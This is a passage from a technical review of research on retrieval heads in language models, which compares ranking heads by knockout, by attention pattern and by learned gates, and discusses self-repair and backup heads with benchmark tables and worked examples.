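Pruning probably contributes. The 14 deleted layers contain 448 heads, any of which could in principle read the newline summaries if L17H24 failed to. The MLPs in those layers could also amplify a weak preference for the right letter. In the pruned model, layer 17 is the last layer that can move the letter to the final position, and 31 of its 32 heads are off. An ablation in the pruned model can show that no other remaining component moves the letter there, but not that the complete model has no alternative.

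A direct test would remove L17H24 from the complete model, measure the drop in MMLU score, and repeat this after cutting one layer, two layers and so on from the end. If the drop were about 40 points throughout, the pruning would not have changed how important the head appears. If it started small and grew as layers were cut, the growth would show how much the later layers had been making up for the missing head.

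Pruning can also miss a mechanism. Bick and colleagues note that a Gather head and its Aggregate head may be several layers apart, with intermediate steps between them, so cutting layers is a poor way to find them. For such cases they recommend activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt.

### Removing ten, twenty and thirty heads

For benchmarks that need more knowledge than the pruned model has left, Bick and colleagues removed only the heads at the top of the key-value ranking from the full models. Besides MMLU and the knowledge tests, they used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, and SWDE, in which it extracts facts from the text of web pages. Each cell below gives the scores in percent after removing 0, 10, 20 and 30 heads.

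| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3 / 53.1 / 32.2 / 29.9 | 28.7 / 17.4 / 9.1 / 5.6 | 85.8 / 81.9 / 57.5 / 47.5 | 60.5 / 59.4 / 58.7 / 58.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.1 / 61.9 / 38.1 / 38.7 | 27.3 / 21.7 / 9.4 / 7.8 | 90.8 / 87.3 / 79.5 / 74.0 | 68.5 / 67.1 / 64.8 / 64.4 |
| Llamba-3B | 52.5 / 42.6 / 41.3 / 41.2 | not run | 21.3 / 18.6 / 18.1 / 18.1 | 63.8 / 63.7 / 63.1 / 62.6 |
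| Llamba-8B | 60.7 / 59.6 / 59.0 / 58.1 | not run | 20.0 / 18.3 / 18.6 / 18.1 | 69.1 / 68.8 / 68.6 / 68.2 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 55.7 / 42.4 / 37.2 / – | 57.4 / 24.7 / 6.5 / – | 89.5 / 84.3 / 74.4 / – | 66.8 / 64.8 / 62.6 / – |
| Zamba2-7B | 65.1 / 63.0 / 57.3 / 54.0 | 60.5 / 40.1 / 27.6 / 18.4 | 91.7 / 80.0 / 75.1 / 43.7 | 70.6 / 68.7 / 67.5 / 67.3 |

Llama-3.2-3B gives the clearest result. Removing 30 of its 672 heads lowers its MMLU score almost to chance and cuts its GSM8K score by four-fifths, but its score on the knowledge tests falls by only 2.5 points. The model loses 86% of its score above chance on MMLU and about 9% on the knowledge tests. The row for Llama-3.1-8B looks similar but is less reliable, because the ranking published under that model's name probably belongs to another model. If the experimenters did remove the heads on that list, the row would mostly show how much damage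 removing a poorly chosen set of heads can do.

The damage doesn't follow the ranking closely. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the first ten heads lowered the MMLU score by 7 points and removing the next ten lowered it by another 21, although each of the first ten mattered more on the dictionary test. Perhaps the lower-ranked heads matter more for MMLU, or perhaps they compensated for the loss of the first ten until they were removed too. Removing heads 11 to 20 while leaving the top ten in place would help distinguish these explanations.

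Llama-3.1-8B keeps over 80% of its SWDE score after losing 30 heads, but less than a third of its GSM8K score. This is also puzzling, because SWDE is the most direct retrieval test of the four. Long written solutions may be more fragile because errors accumulate. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it finishes correctly in 60% of cases. At 80% per step, it does so in only 11%. A moderate loss of reliability can therefore cause a large fall on GSM8K, so the fall doesn't mean that arithmetic problems depend on retrieval more than web pages do.

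### Why Llamba-8B declines slowly

Removing the same number of heads from Llamba-8B lowers its MMLU score by only 2.6 points. Bick and colleagues attribute both this small drop and the model's flat single-head ranking to redundancy among weak recurrent heads. The pruned Llamba-8B fits this explanation because it fails only partially when it loses one of the two roles.

But the group experiment is weak evidence for redundancy. If the experimenters followed the key-value ranking, which misses the three heads that the pruned Llamba-8B needs for MMLU, they removed 30 heads and left the most relevant ones in place. We would then expect a slow decline whether or not the heads are redundant. SWDE adds little evidence because Llamba-8B starts at 20%, which leaves little room for its score to fall.

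Llamba-3B, which is also recurrent, loses 10 points on MMLU when the first ten heads are knocked out, more than either Llama model loses. Knocking out further heads hardly changes its score. The model seems to have a small group of important heads and many unimportant ones.

The LAMBADA results support the same conclusion. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Llamba-8B's perplexity rises from 4.1 to 6.3 without ten heads and to 7.4 without 30, while Llama-3.1-8B's rises from 3.4 to 4.2 and 7.3. On this test, the first ten heads matter more in Llamba-8B, the recurrent model. Bick and colleagues write that Llamba-8B keeps over 95% of its performance on retrieval and knowledge tasks without 30 heads, which is true of MMLU and the knowledge tests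 but not of LAMBADA or SWDE.

### The two Zamba2 hybrids

Zamba2-2.7B's performance falls as steeply as the transformers'. Removing 20 attention heads cuts its GSM8K score from 57.4% to 6.5%, even though all its recurrent layers are intact. Zamba2-7B's MMLU score declines more slowly, reaching 37.7% only after 50 heads are removed. The head count is misleading here, because the first 20 entries in the model's ranking are uses of just four sets of shared head weights.

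In a separate experiment on Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues chose nine heads especially important for MMLU, seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59, though elsewhere the paper gives the number as six. They zeroed only the last row of each head's attention matrix, which holds the weights that the final position puts on earlier ones. The heads still worked at every other position but moved no information to the final one, where the model answers. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on the knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

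Removing 60 heads chosen by the key-value retrieval test left MMLU accuracy at 36.2%, and removing just nine chosen for MMLU left it slightly lower. Only three of those nine are among the 50 highest-ranked heads for key-value retrieval. The retrieval ranking finds heads that matter for MMLU, but inefficiently in this model.

### What stable knowledge scores control for

The knowledge tests are a control in all these experiments. They rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that removing 20 or 30 heads breaks the model as a whole. Without those heads, the model still ranks full-text answers almost as well as before, so it can evidently process ordinary sentences and recall facts.

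The tests don't isolate retrieval, though. They use short texts and require no writing, so they would also miss damage to following instructions, keeping to an answer format or using a long context in other ways. The missing control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably from the same layers, and run the same benchmarks.

Removing random heads as a control can itself lower accuracy substantially. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) reports accuracy on tasks that models learn from examples in the prompt. Removing random heads lowered accuracy only from 74.8% to 73.5% in Llama2-13B, but from 75.1% to 48.2% in Llama2-7B and from 66.2% to 36.5% in Gemma-2B. Removing induction heads left all three models at about 1%, so it still had a much larger effect than removing random heads.

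The difference was smaller in *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning that removed 512 of a model's 1,920 heads. Accuracy was 28% after removing heads that focus on particular earlier sentences and 37% after removing other heads at random. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference in either case. Bick and colleagues removed an even smaller share, 3% to 4.5% of the heads in the two Llama models, so random removals might have done little harm, but the result for Llama2-7B is a reason to check.

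### One exam in two formats

Bick and colleagues also varied the format of ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions and one of the six knowledge tests, while keeping the questions the same. In the regular version, the experimenter scores the text of each option. In the chat version, the model writes an answer, which has to match the correct one exactly.

| Model | Format | 0 removed | 10 removed | 20 removed | 30 removed |
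|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | chat | 76.8 | 72.2 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | regular | 45.5 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | chat | 84.3 | 77.1 | 49.3 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | regular | 54.9 | 51.6 | 47.3 | 47.9 |

The intact models score about 30 points higher in the chat version. After 20 removals, the advantage shrinks to 8 points in the smaller model and 2 in the larger one. Both versions use the same questions, so a loss of scientific knowledge can't explain why the chat score falls so much further.

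Bick and colleagues suggest that the chat format demands more retrieval because it spreads the relevant content over several turns of dialogue. That may be inaccurate, because the chat version of ARC-Challenge applies a chat template and by default gives no worked examples, according to NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* documentation, so there would be no earlier turns to search. *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging* (Borchmann, 2025) offers a likelier reason. It attributes much of the test's apparent difficulty to set-ups that prevent a model from comparing the options directly. If the chat prompt lists the options, the model can compare them, but it then has to look back and pick one, which is what Gather and Aggregate heads do.

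The chat version also requires the model to write its answer in the expected form, and a damaged model may fail at that even if it has found the right option. MMLU helps separate the two problems because it lists the options but requires only a letter. Removing 20 heads lowered the two Llama models' MMLU scores by 28 and 30 points, so trouble with writing can't be the whole explanation.

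## Ranking heads by attention pattern or by learned gates

Ranking heads by knockout takes a separate run of the test for every head. Recording where the heads attend lets an experimenter score all of them from the same runs, and much of the published work on "retrieval heads" does this. But an attention weight measures how much a head attends to a token, not whether the model's performance depends on the information the head gets from it.

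### Counting copied tokens

The best-known score comes from *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, who are told to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

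While the model writes its answer, a head earns credit for a token if two conditions hold. The prompt token with the head's largest attention weight must lie inside the needle, and it must be the same token that the model is writing. If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies in this sense and $k$ is the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h)=\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle has ten tokens and the model reproduces them all. At seven steps, the head attends most to the matching token in the needle. At two steps it attends most to the first token of the prompt, a common attention sink, and at one step to a copy of the right word outside the needle. Its score is 7/10. Since only the largest weight counts, a head with 0.45 of its attention on the right token and 0.46 on the sink gets no credit for that step. A head whose attention is spread thinly can get full credit with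 a weight of only 0.05 on the right token.

Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. Between 45% and 73% of the heads scored zero. Only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for counting as a retrieval head.

They then masked the top-scoring heads and tested the models on new needles. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100, while masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. This was the first result to show, for long prompts, that a small set of heads chosen by attention alone could be necessary for retrieval. The models left out part of the needle, such as the park, when only the strongest heads were masked, and made up an answer when more were masked.

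They also found that masking retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct hardly changed its MMLU score when the model answered without written reasoning. This conflicts with the group knockouts by Bick and colleagues, where removing 20 heads from Llama-3.2-3B lowered its MMLU score by 28 points. The models differ, but the definition of the retrieval score may also explain the conflict. When a model answers a multiple-choice question by writing a letter, an Aggregate head attends to a newline instead of that letter, so the head gets no credit in the retrieval score.

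### A fixed list or a changing one

In a Llama-2-7B model trained for longer texts, Wu and colleagues found 12 heads that copied something in every context tested, while weaker heads copied only certain tokens. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads copy at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the 1,024 heads copy at an average step, but 238 copy at least once.

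They also ran each step twice, and on the second pass masked exactly the heads that had copied on the first. This hurt retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads, on average, from the top of a fixed ranking. Other heads partly took over, including four to seven of the fixed top 20, but accuracy fell from 100% to zero once 20 heads were masked.

A long fixed list includes most of the active heads, judging by the overlaps Lin and colleagues report, although they conclude that it leaves most of them out. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set. The index is 0.35 between the active heads and the fixed top 20, and drops to 0.124 for the top 100. But even if all 13 active heads were on the list of 100, the index would be only 0.13. Working backward from the averages, about 8 or 9 of the 13 active heads are in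 the top 20, and about 12 are in the top 100.

So the active heads seem to rotate within a fixed pool of about a tenth of this model's heads. Keeping only 20 heads would leave out four or five of those active in a typical step.

### Attention from the question

A model can also retrieve without copying. If the prompt mentions that someone lives beside the Colosseum and the model answers "Rome", no head has copied the answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score the attention that flows from the question to the relevant passage, whatever the model goes on to write. With $\alpha_{ij}$ for the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, as before, the score on one example is

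$$\text{QRscore}(h)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\ \sum_{j\in D^*}\alpha_{ij}$$

where $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant passages. The experimenter needs to know which passage is relevant but doesn't need the answer.

Zhang and colleagues averaged this over 70 examples from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the 32 highest-ranked heads almost completely destroyed performance on the needle test. Masking the top 32 by Wu and colleagues' score did much less damage. The older score had an advantage because it, unlike the new one, was computed on needle tests, so the result is good evidence that literal copying is a poor guide to which heads matter most.

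Averaging over the question's tokens can also underrate a head that attends to the right passage from only one of them. Suppose a question has 20 tokens, and a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the right passage from the last token and none from the others. Its score is 0.9/20, or 0.045. A head that puts only 0.1 on the passage from every token scores 0.1, more than twice as much.

*HeadMem* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a ranking of heads depends on which tokens the attention is measured from. It uses a few of a model's heads to search long documents. These heads read the question on its own and select 2,048 tokens of the document for the model to reread. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,000-token documents, the selected tokens contained the answer in 78% to 82% of cases when the heads were ranked by attention from all the question's tokens, but in only 33% to 40% when they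 were ranked by attention from the prompt's last token. Both searches used all the question's tokens, which favors the first ranking, but the gap still shows that the two rankings chose different heads.

Ma and colleagues also compared their chosen heads with random ones, a control missing from the group knockouts. When they masked their 16 chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B, its score on a set of long-context tasks fell from 82.5 to 54.4. For 23 random sets of 16 heads from the same layers, the median score was 79.3. The mean was about 75.5, so a few of the random sets must have lowered the score much more than the rest. With 64 heads masked, the score was 7.1 for the chosen heads and a median of 48.2 for random ones. The chosen heads clearly matter more than random ones, but masking almost any 64 heads would have caused a large part of the loss.

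### What a head writes

Both scores ignore the head's output. Two heads can attend to the same token and add completely different vectors to the residual stream, because each has its own value and output matrices. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measure how far the output pushes the model toward the right answer. If $u_y$ is the vector the model uses to compute the score of the answer token $y$, the contribution that a head carries from position $j$ to position $i$ is

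$$\phi_{ij}=u_y\cdot\left(\alpha_{ij}\,W_Ov_j\right)$$

A head's score is its total contribution over the needle minus its average contribution over equally long stretches of the remaining text. In the paper's example, a head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes nothing because its output is at right angles to $u_y$, while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

They tested the ranking on NoLiMa, a needle test whose questions share no words with the needle. They measured ROUGE-L, the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B's ROUGE-L was 0.401 with no heads disabled. Disabling the top 50 heads by the new score reduced it to 0.000, while disabling the top 50 by Wu and colleagues' score reduced it only to 0.292. When they recomputed Wu and colleagues' score on NoLiMa and disabled the top five heads, ROUGE-L rose slightly, to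 0.428, so the model did not need those heads even though they attended to the right token.

Measuring the output accounts for only part of the improvement. Gema and colleagues also tested a version that compares the needle with the rest of the text in the same way but uses only attention weights. Disabling its top 50 heads brought Qwen3-8B down to 0.148, so the comparison explains much of the gain. In Gemma-3-27B, removing the top 20 heads ranked by the attention-only version did more damage, leaving ROUGE-L at 0.118, compared with 0.369 when the full score was used.

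The new score also has a gap, because it counts only what a head adds directly to the final prediction and excludes information that a later layer has to process first. It therefore misses Gather heads, which affect the answer only through an Aggregate head. Wu and colleagues' score misses Gather heads because they don't copy the answer token into the output, and the query-focused score misses them because they don't read from the question. A knockout can find them because it measures both direct and indirect effects on the answer.

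*MultAttnAttrib* (2026) directly compares the two approaches for finding the heads that best trace an answer back to its source in documents with text and images. Heads selected by intervening on them consistently did better than heads selected by attention, although the attention method required less compute.

### Gates that learn which heads need the whole text

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, wanted to reduce the size of the KV cache, so they asked how well each head could manage with only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. They call this restricted form streaming attention. During a short training run, each head's output is a mixture of the two forms,

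$$\text{output}=g\cdot\text{full attention}+(1-g)\cdot\text{streaming attention}$$

where the gate $g$ starts at 1 and can fall to 0. All the other weights of the model stay fixed. The training data are long texts with ten random 32-word passkeys, which the model has to repeat at the end. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\left\lVert H^{(n)}_{\text{full}}[t]-H^{(n)}_{\text{mixed}}[t]\right\rVert^2+0.05\sum_h|g_h|$$

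where $H[t]$ is the model's last hidden vector at passkey token $t$. The first term keeps the model's behavior close to the original, and the second pushes every gate toward zero, so a gate stays open only if closing it would change the output too much. After 2,000 steps, the engineer sets a threshold, gives full attention to the heads above it and restricts the rest to streaming.

Llama-2-7B with full attention in 25% of its heads, and Llama-3-8B with full attention in 50%, were about as accurate on the needle test as the original models. In Mistral-7B, selecting heads by learned gates also worked better than selecting them by attention pattern, although both methods used the same passkey texts.

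Unlike in a knockout ranking, the gates train together, so the result reflects how the model performs when many heads lose long-range attention at once. A restricted head also keeps processing nearby text instead of having its output removed. This makes the gate a closer match for a conversion, where a more efficient component replaces the head. But it also means that a vital head can have a closed gate. For example, a Gather head that summarizes a short dictionary entry needs only the last few tokens, and restricted heads could still attend to 256 recent tokens during training.

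The gates are also too coarse to rank single heads in many current models. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, and one gate applies to the whole group. If 5% of the heads needed the full text and were spread at random, about 19% of the groups would contain at least one of them. A share of 50% for groups therefore can't be compared with Wu and colleagues' estimate of about 5% for heads.

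### How far the rankings agree

Several papers count the heads that two rankings have in common. The table also gives the number that two random lists of the same length would share. "Copying" is Wu and colleagues' score, and "output" is Gema and colleagues'. The contrastive ranking is from *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025), which selects heads for sorting search results by relevance.

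| Model | Rankings | List length | Shared | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | copying, query-focused | 32 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | copying, query-focused | 64 | 32 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | contrastive, copying | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | contrastive, query-focused | 8 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | contrastive, copying | 8 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | contrastive, query-focused | 8 | 2 | 0.1 |
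| Qwen3-8B | output, activation patching | 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | output, activation patching | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |

Nearly all the overlaps are far above chance, but none exceeds half the list. Longer lists overlap more. The rankings by copying and by query-focused attention share a quarter of their top 32 heads and half of their top 64, so they differ more in the order of heads than in which heads belong in the wider pool. The choice of method matters most for engineers who plan to keep only ten or twenty heads.

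None of these comparisons includes a ranking by single knockouts. A direct test would be to rank one model's heads by knockout, copying and query-focused attention on the same prompts, then remove the top 20 heads on each list from the model. Until someone runs that test, findings about heads chosen by attention can't be assumed to hold for heads chosen by knockout.

### The same heads in related models

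Attention scores take little enough compute to be calculated for whole families of models. Wu and colleagues used them to check whether models derived from a common base have the same retrieval heads. They compared Llama-2-7B and Yi-6B with versions trained further on longer texts, and Qwen1.5-14B and Mistral-7B with their chat versions. They also compared Mistral-7B with Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has several MLPs in each layer and uses only some of them for each token. Mixtral's developers presumably made it by copying Mistral-7B's layers and making several copies of each MLP.

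In every case, the correlation between the retrieval scores of the base and derived models was above 0.8. Between unrelated families it was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to different training, but it would be low anyway because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 7 of one family need not correspond to head 7 of another, even if both models contain the same kinds of heads.

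In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models adapted from text to images, video and sound. They scored heads in 18 models by attention from the question to the evidence, minus the attention that remains when the question is uninformative. On text retrieval, the head rankings in the SALMONN audio-visual models correlated at 0.97 or higher with those in the vision-language models they came from.

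The heads also still mattered for retrieval in the adapted model. Wang and colleagues hid a number in a video's soundtrack and asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B for it. Removing the top 5% of heads reduced accuracy from 98.3% to zero, while removing the same number of heads from each layer at random left it at 96.9%. This goes further than a correlation between attention patterns because it tests whether the model needs the heads and controls for which layers they are in.

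These results are weak evidence about what happens when most of the attention is removed, because in each case the developers kept every attention layer and started from its trained weights. Longer texts, chat training and new kinds of input added uses for the heads but did not require retrieval to move elsewhere. Even the conversion to a mixture of experts changed the MLPs and left the attention heads in place. High correlations are to be expected if further training makes only small changes to the query and key matrices.

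Converting a transformer to a hybrid removes most of its attention heads, and new recurrent heads can learn to do part of the retrieval, as one did in the conversion of Llama-3.2-1B. A high correlation between two complete transformers can't rule that out. Wu and colleagues thought that retrieval might require full attention, since they knew of no linear-attention or state-space model that passed the needle test, but they didn't alter any model's architecture to find out how much full attention was needed.

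### Training the heads directly

Two papers from 2026 use retrieval heads to improve a model. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, had a model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and trained the model to prefer the intact version's answers. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, from 46.40 to 48.68 at 128,000 tokens, although the training requests averaged only 64 tokens.

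Masking random heads instead gave 47.04, so about a quarter of the gain didn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. In Qwen3-8B the gain was 0.89 points, and random masking did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki found larger gains in models whose retrieval scores are concentrated in fewer heads. This fits the idea that masking a few heads removes a distinct ability only if that ability depends on few heads.

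Wang and colleagues ranked a document's pages by the attention from the question to each page in 16 retrieval heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. They then trained the model to put more of this attention on the relevant page than on a misleading one. The share of questions for which the right page came first rose from 56.45% to 62.48%. Random heads also improved with training but remained far less accurate. The result shows that training can improve how well the 16 heads rank pages. Wang and colleagues selected these heads before training and kept the same set throughout, so they didn't test whether the same heads would still rank highest afterward.

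## What a knockout ranking cannot show

Attention scores don't show whether a model needs a head. Knocking out the head tests this directly, but the other heads stay in place, so the result also depends on what they can do.

### Two heads, two arrangements

Suppose a model answers every dictionary question correctly when its lookup works, and guesses with 5% accuracy when it fails. Only two of its heads, A and B, contribute to the lookup. In one version of the model, either head can perform the lookup alone. In another, A gathers the entries and B picks the right one, so the model needs both.

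| Arrangement | Accuracy without A | Without B | Without both | Scores of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Both heads are needed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 and 95 |

Removing both heads costs 95 points in either version. But single knockouts give A and B the lowest possible score in the first version and the highest in the second. What separates the two cases is the interaction

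$$I_{AB}-I_A-I_B$$

where $I_{AB}$ is the loss from removing both heads. It is +95 when either head is enough, −95 when both are needed, and zero when the separate losses simply add up. A ranking of single heads contains $I_A$ and $I_B$ but not $I_{AB}$.

In a model with one Gather head and two interchangeable Aggregate heads, the Gather head scores 95 and each Aggregate head scores 0, the same as a head that does nothing. An engineer who kept only the top-ranked head would keep the Gather head, which prepares the entries, and remove both heads that can do the lookup. With three interchangeable Aggregate heads, even knocking out every pair of heads would not identify them.

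A high score is also ambiguous, because any component that retrieval depends on will get one. When Zeng and colleagues removed the earliest linear-attention layer from Qwen3.5, retrieval collapsed, but a layer that early may only prepare the text for the layers that do the retrieving.

The best defense of the method is that real heads seldom duplicate each other exactly. If B can replace A on only 70% of the prompts, removing A still lowers accuracy by 28.5 points. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model needs the head on this test. A low score is weak evidence that it doesn't, and how weak depends on how well the remaining heads compensate. Researchers have measured this compensation mostly on tasks other than dictionary lookup.

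### Backup heads and self-repair

The first clear case came from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. In one, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text stops after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is Mary. The model gives the right name a higher logit (the score that the softmax turns into a probability) than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences. Three "name mover" heads attend to the right name from the end of the sentence and copy it into the prediction.

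When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the gap between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. They guessed that dropout was the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, which favors models that still work without any one part.

That guess was wrong, or at least incomplete. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behavior in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. They disabled whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts and compared two measures. The direct effect is what a layer adds to the answer's logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer is disabled and later layers can change their output in response.

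The total effect of removing a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though removal should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. Around the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer that adds 1.0 would appear to add only 0.3. Part of the recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and part came from late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less.

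Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the measurement for single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. In some cases the model did better without the head.

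Some of the repair involves no other head at all. Before making its prediction, the model divides the final vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the division enlarges everything that is left. With $S$ and $S'$ for the size before and after the removal, and $\Delta D$ for the change in the head's direct effect,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

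If the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, then ablating the head lowers the logit by $0.51-0.30=0.21$, less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they warn against taking the figure as precise.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the key-value ranking. Multiplying all logits by the same factor doesn't change which is highest, so if each value in the dictionary is a single token, the final rescaling can't change the model's answer, although compensation by other heads and MLPs still can.

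*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to two heads. These heads lower the score of a token the model is already about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, the model predicts Mary less strongly, so the two heads suppress that prediction less.

Rushing and Nanda also give the best reason not to worry too much about compensation. A few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate rarely changes which ones stand out. If a head's true effect is 50 points and compensation hides 70% of it, the measured effect is still 15 points, far above a typical head's. They add that other components don't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or of heads that copy information about the preceding token, though this is only an informal observation.

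Both points are reasons to trust the top of a retrieval ranking. Further down, about thirty heads are candidates for the last eleven places in Llama-3.2-3B's top 20, and uneven compensation could easily determine which ones get in. The measure of self-repair also covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer. A Gather head contributes almost nothing directly, so these results can't show whether other heads compensate for its loss.

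### Looking for backups after the first removal

One way to find backups is to remove the leading heads first and then test the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do this by comparing the effect of each head before and after the removal of a chosen set $\mathcal S$:

$$\text{comp}_u(\mathcal S)=\mathcal E(\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S})-\mathcal E(\delta z_u)$$

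Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing head $u$ from the intact model, $\delta z_{u\mid\mathcal S}$ is the change from removing it when the heads in $\mathcal S$ are already gone, and $\mathcal E$ measures the size of a change. A backup head scores high because removing it changes the logits more once $\mathcal S$ is gone. The compute grows linearly with the number of heads, whereas testing every combination would be infeasible.

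In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. Ranking by single knockouts did so 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The 94% result depended on removing the right heads first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%.

They also checked that the backups do the repair. Removing the three name movers lowered Mary's lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their usual outputs, so they couldn't compensate, lowered the lead by another 0.57.

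The results are weaker outside this well-known example. In twelve tests involving several kinds of heads, the method's ranking agreed only slightly with how much repair each head did. The agreement averaged 0.12, where 1 is perfect. In eight other models, the heads it selected filled the gaps in a partial account of induction better than random heads did, but they did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five.

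### Do the backups switch on?

The word "backup" suggests a component that waits for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing needs to switch on. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, a decision that runs largely through one or two neurons in each. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually and measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. For component $r$, the contribution followed a nearly straight line,

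$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal favors neither answer, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite answer.

A component with $\text{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.2$ contributes nothing in the normal model, 0.1 when the signal is at half strength, and 0.2 when the signal is gone. The same fixed relation holds throughout, but anyone who compared only the first and last of these states would call the component a dormant backup.

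Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Ahmad and colleagues selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood and tested only one kind of question, so these proportions may not hold for other components or questions. They found the same pattern in seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small. This fits Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups were already contributing before anyone removed the name movers.

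Opposition between components is also common in unaltered models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers.

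If the opposition is already there before the head is removed, a small knockout score can still correctly measure the head's net effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the answer's logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3, which correctly measures how much worse the model gets without it but understates how strongly the head itself supports the answer. The score may also mislead an engineer planning a conversion, because the conversion can remove the opposing component and leave the head with more influence than it had in the teacher.

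### What to put in the head's place

Knocking out a head means replacing its output with another value, and zero is not a neutral choice. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. Setting the output to zero removes that constant along with the information about the prompt, so later layers receive a combination of inputs that no text would have produced.

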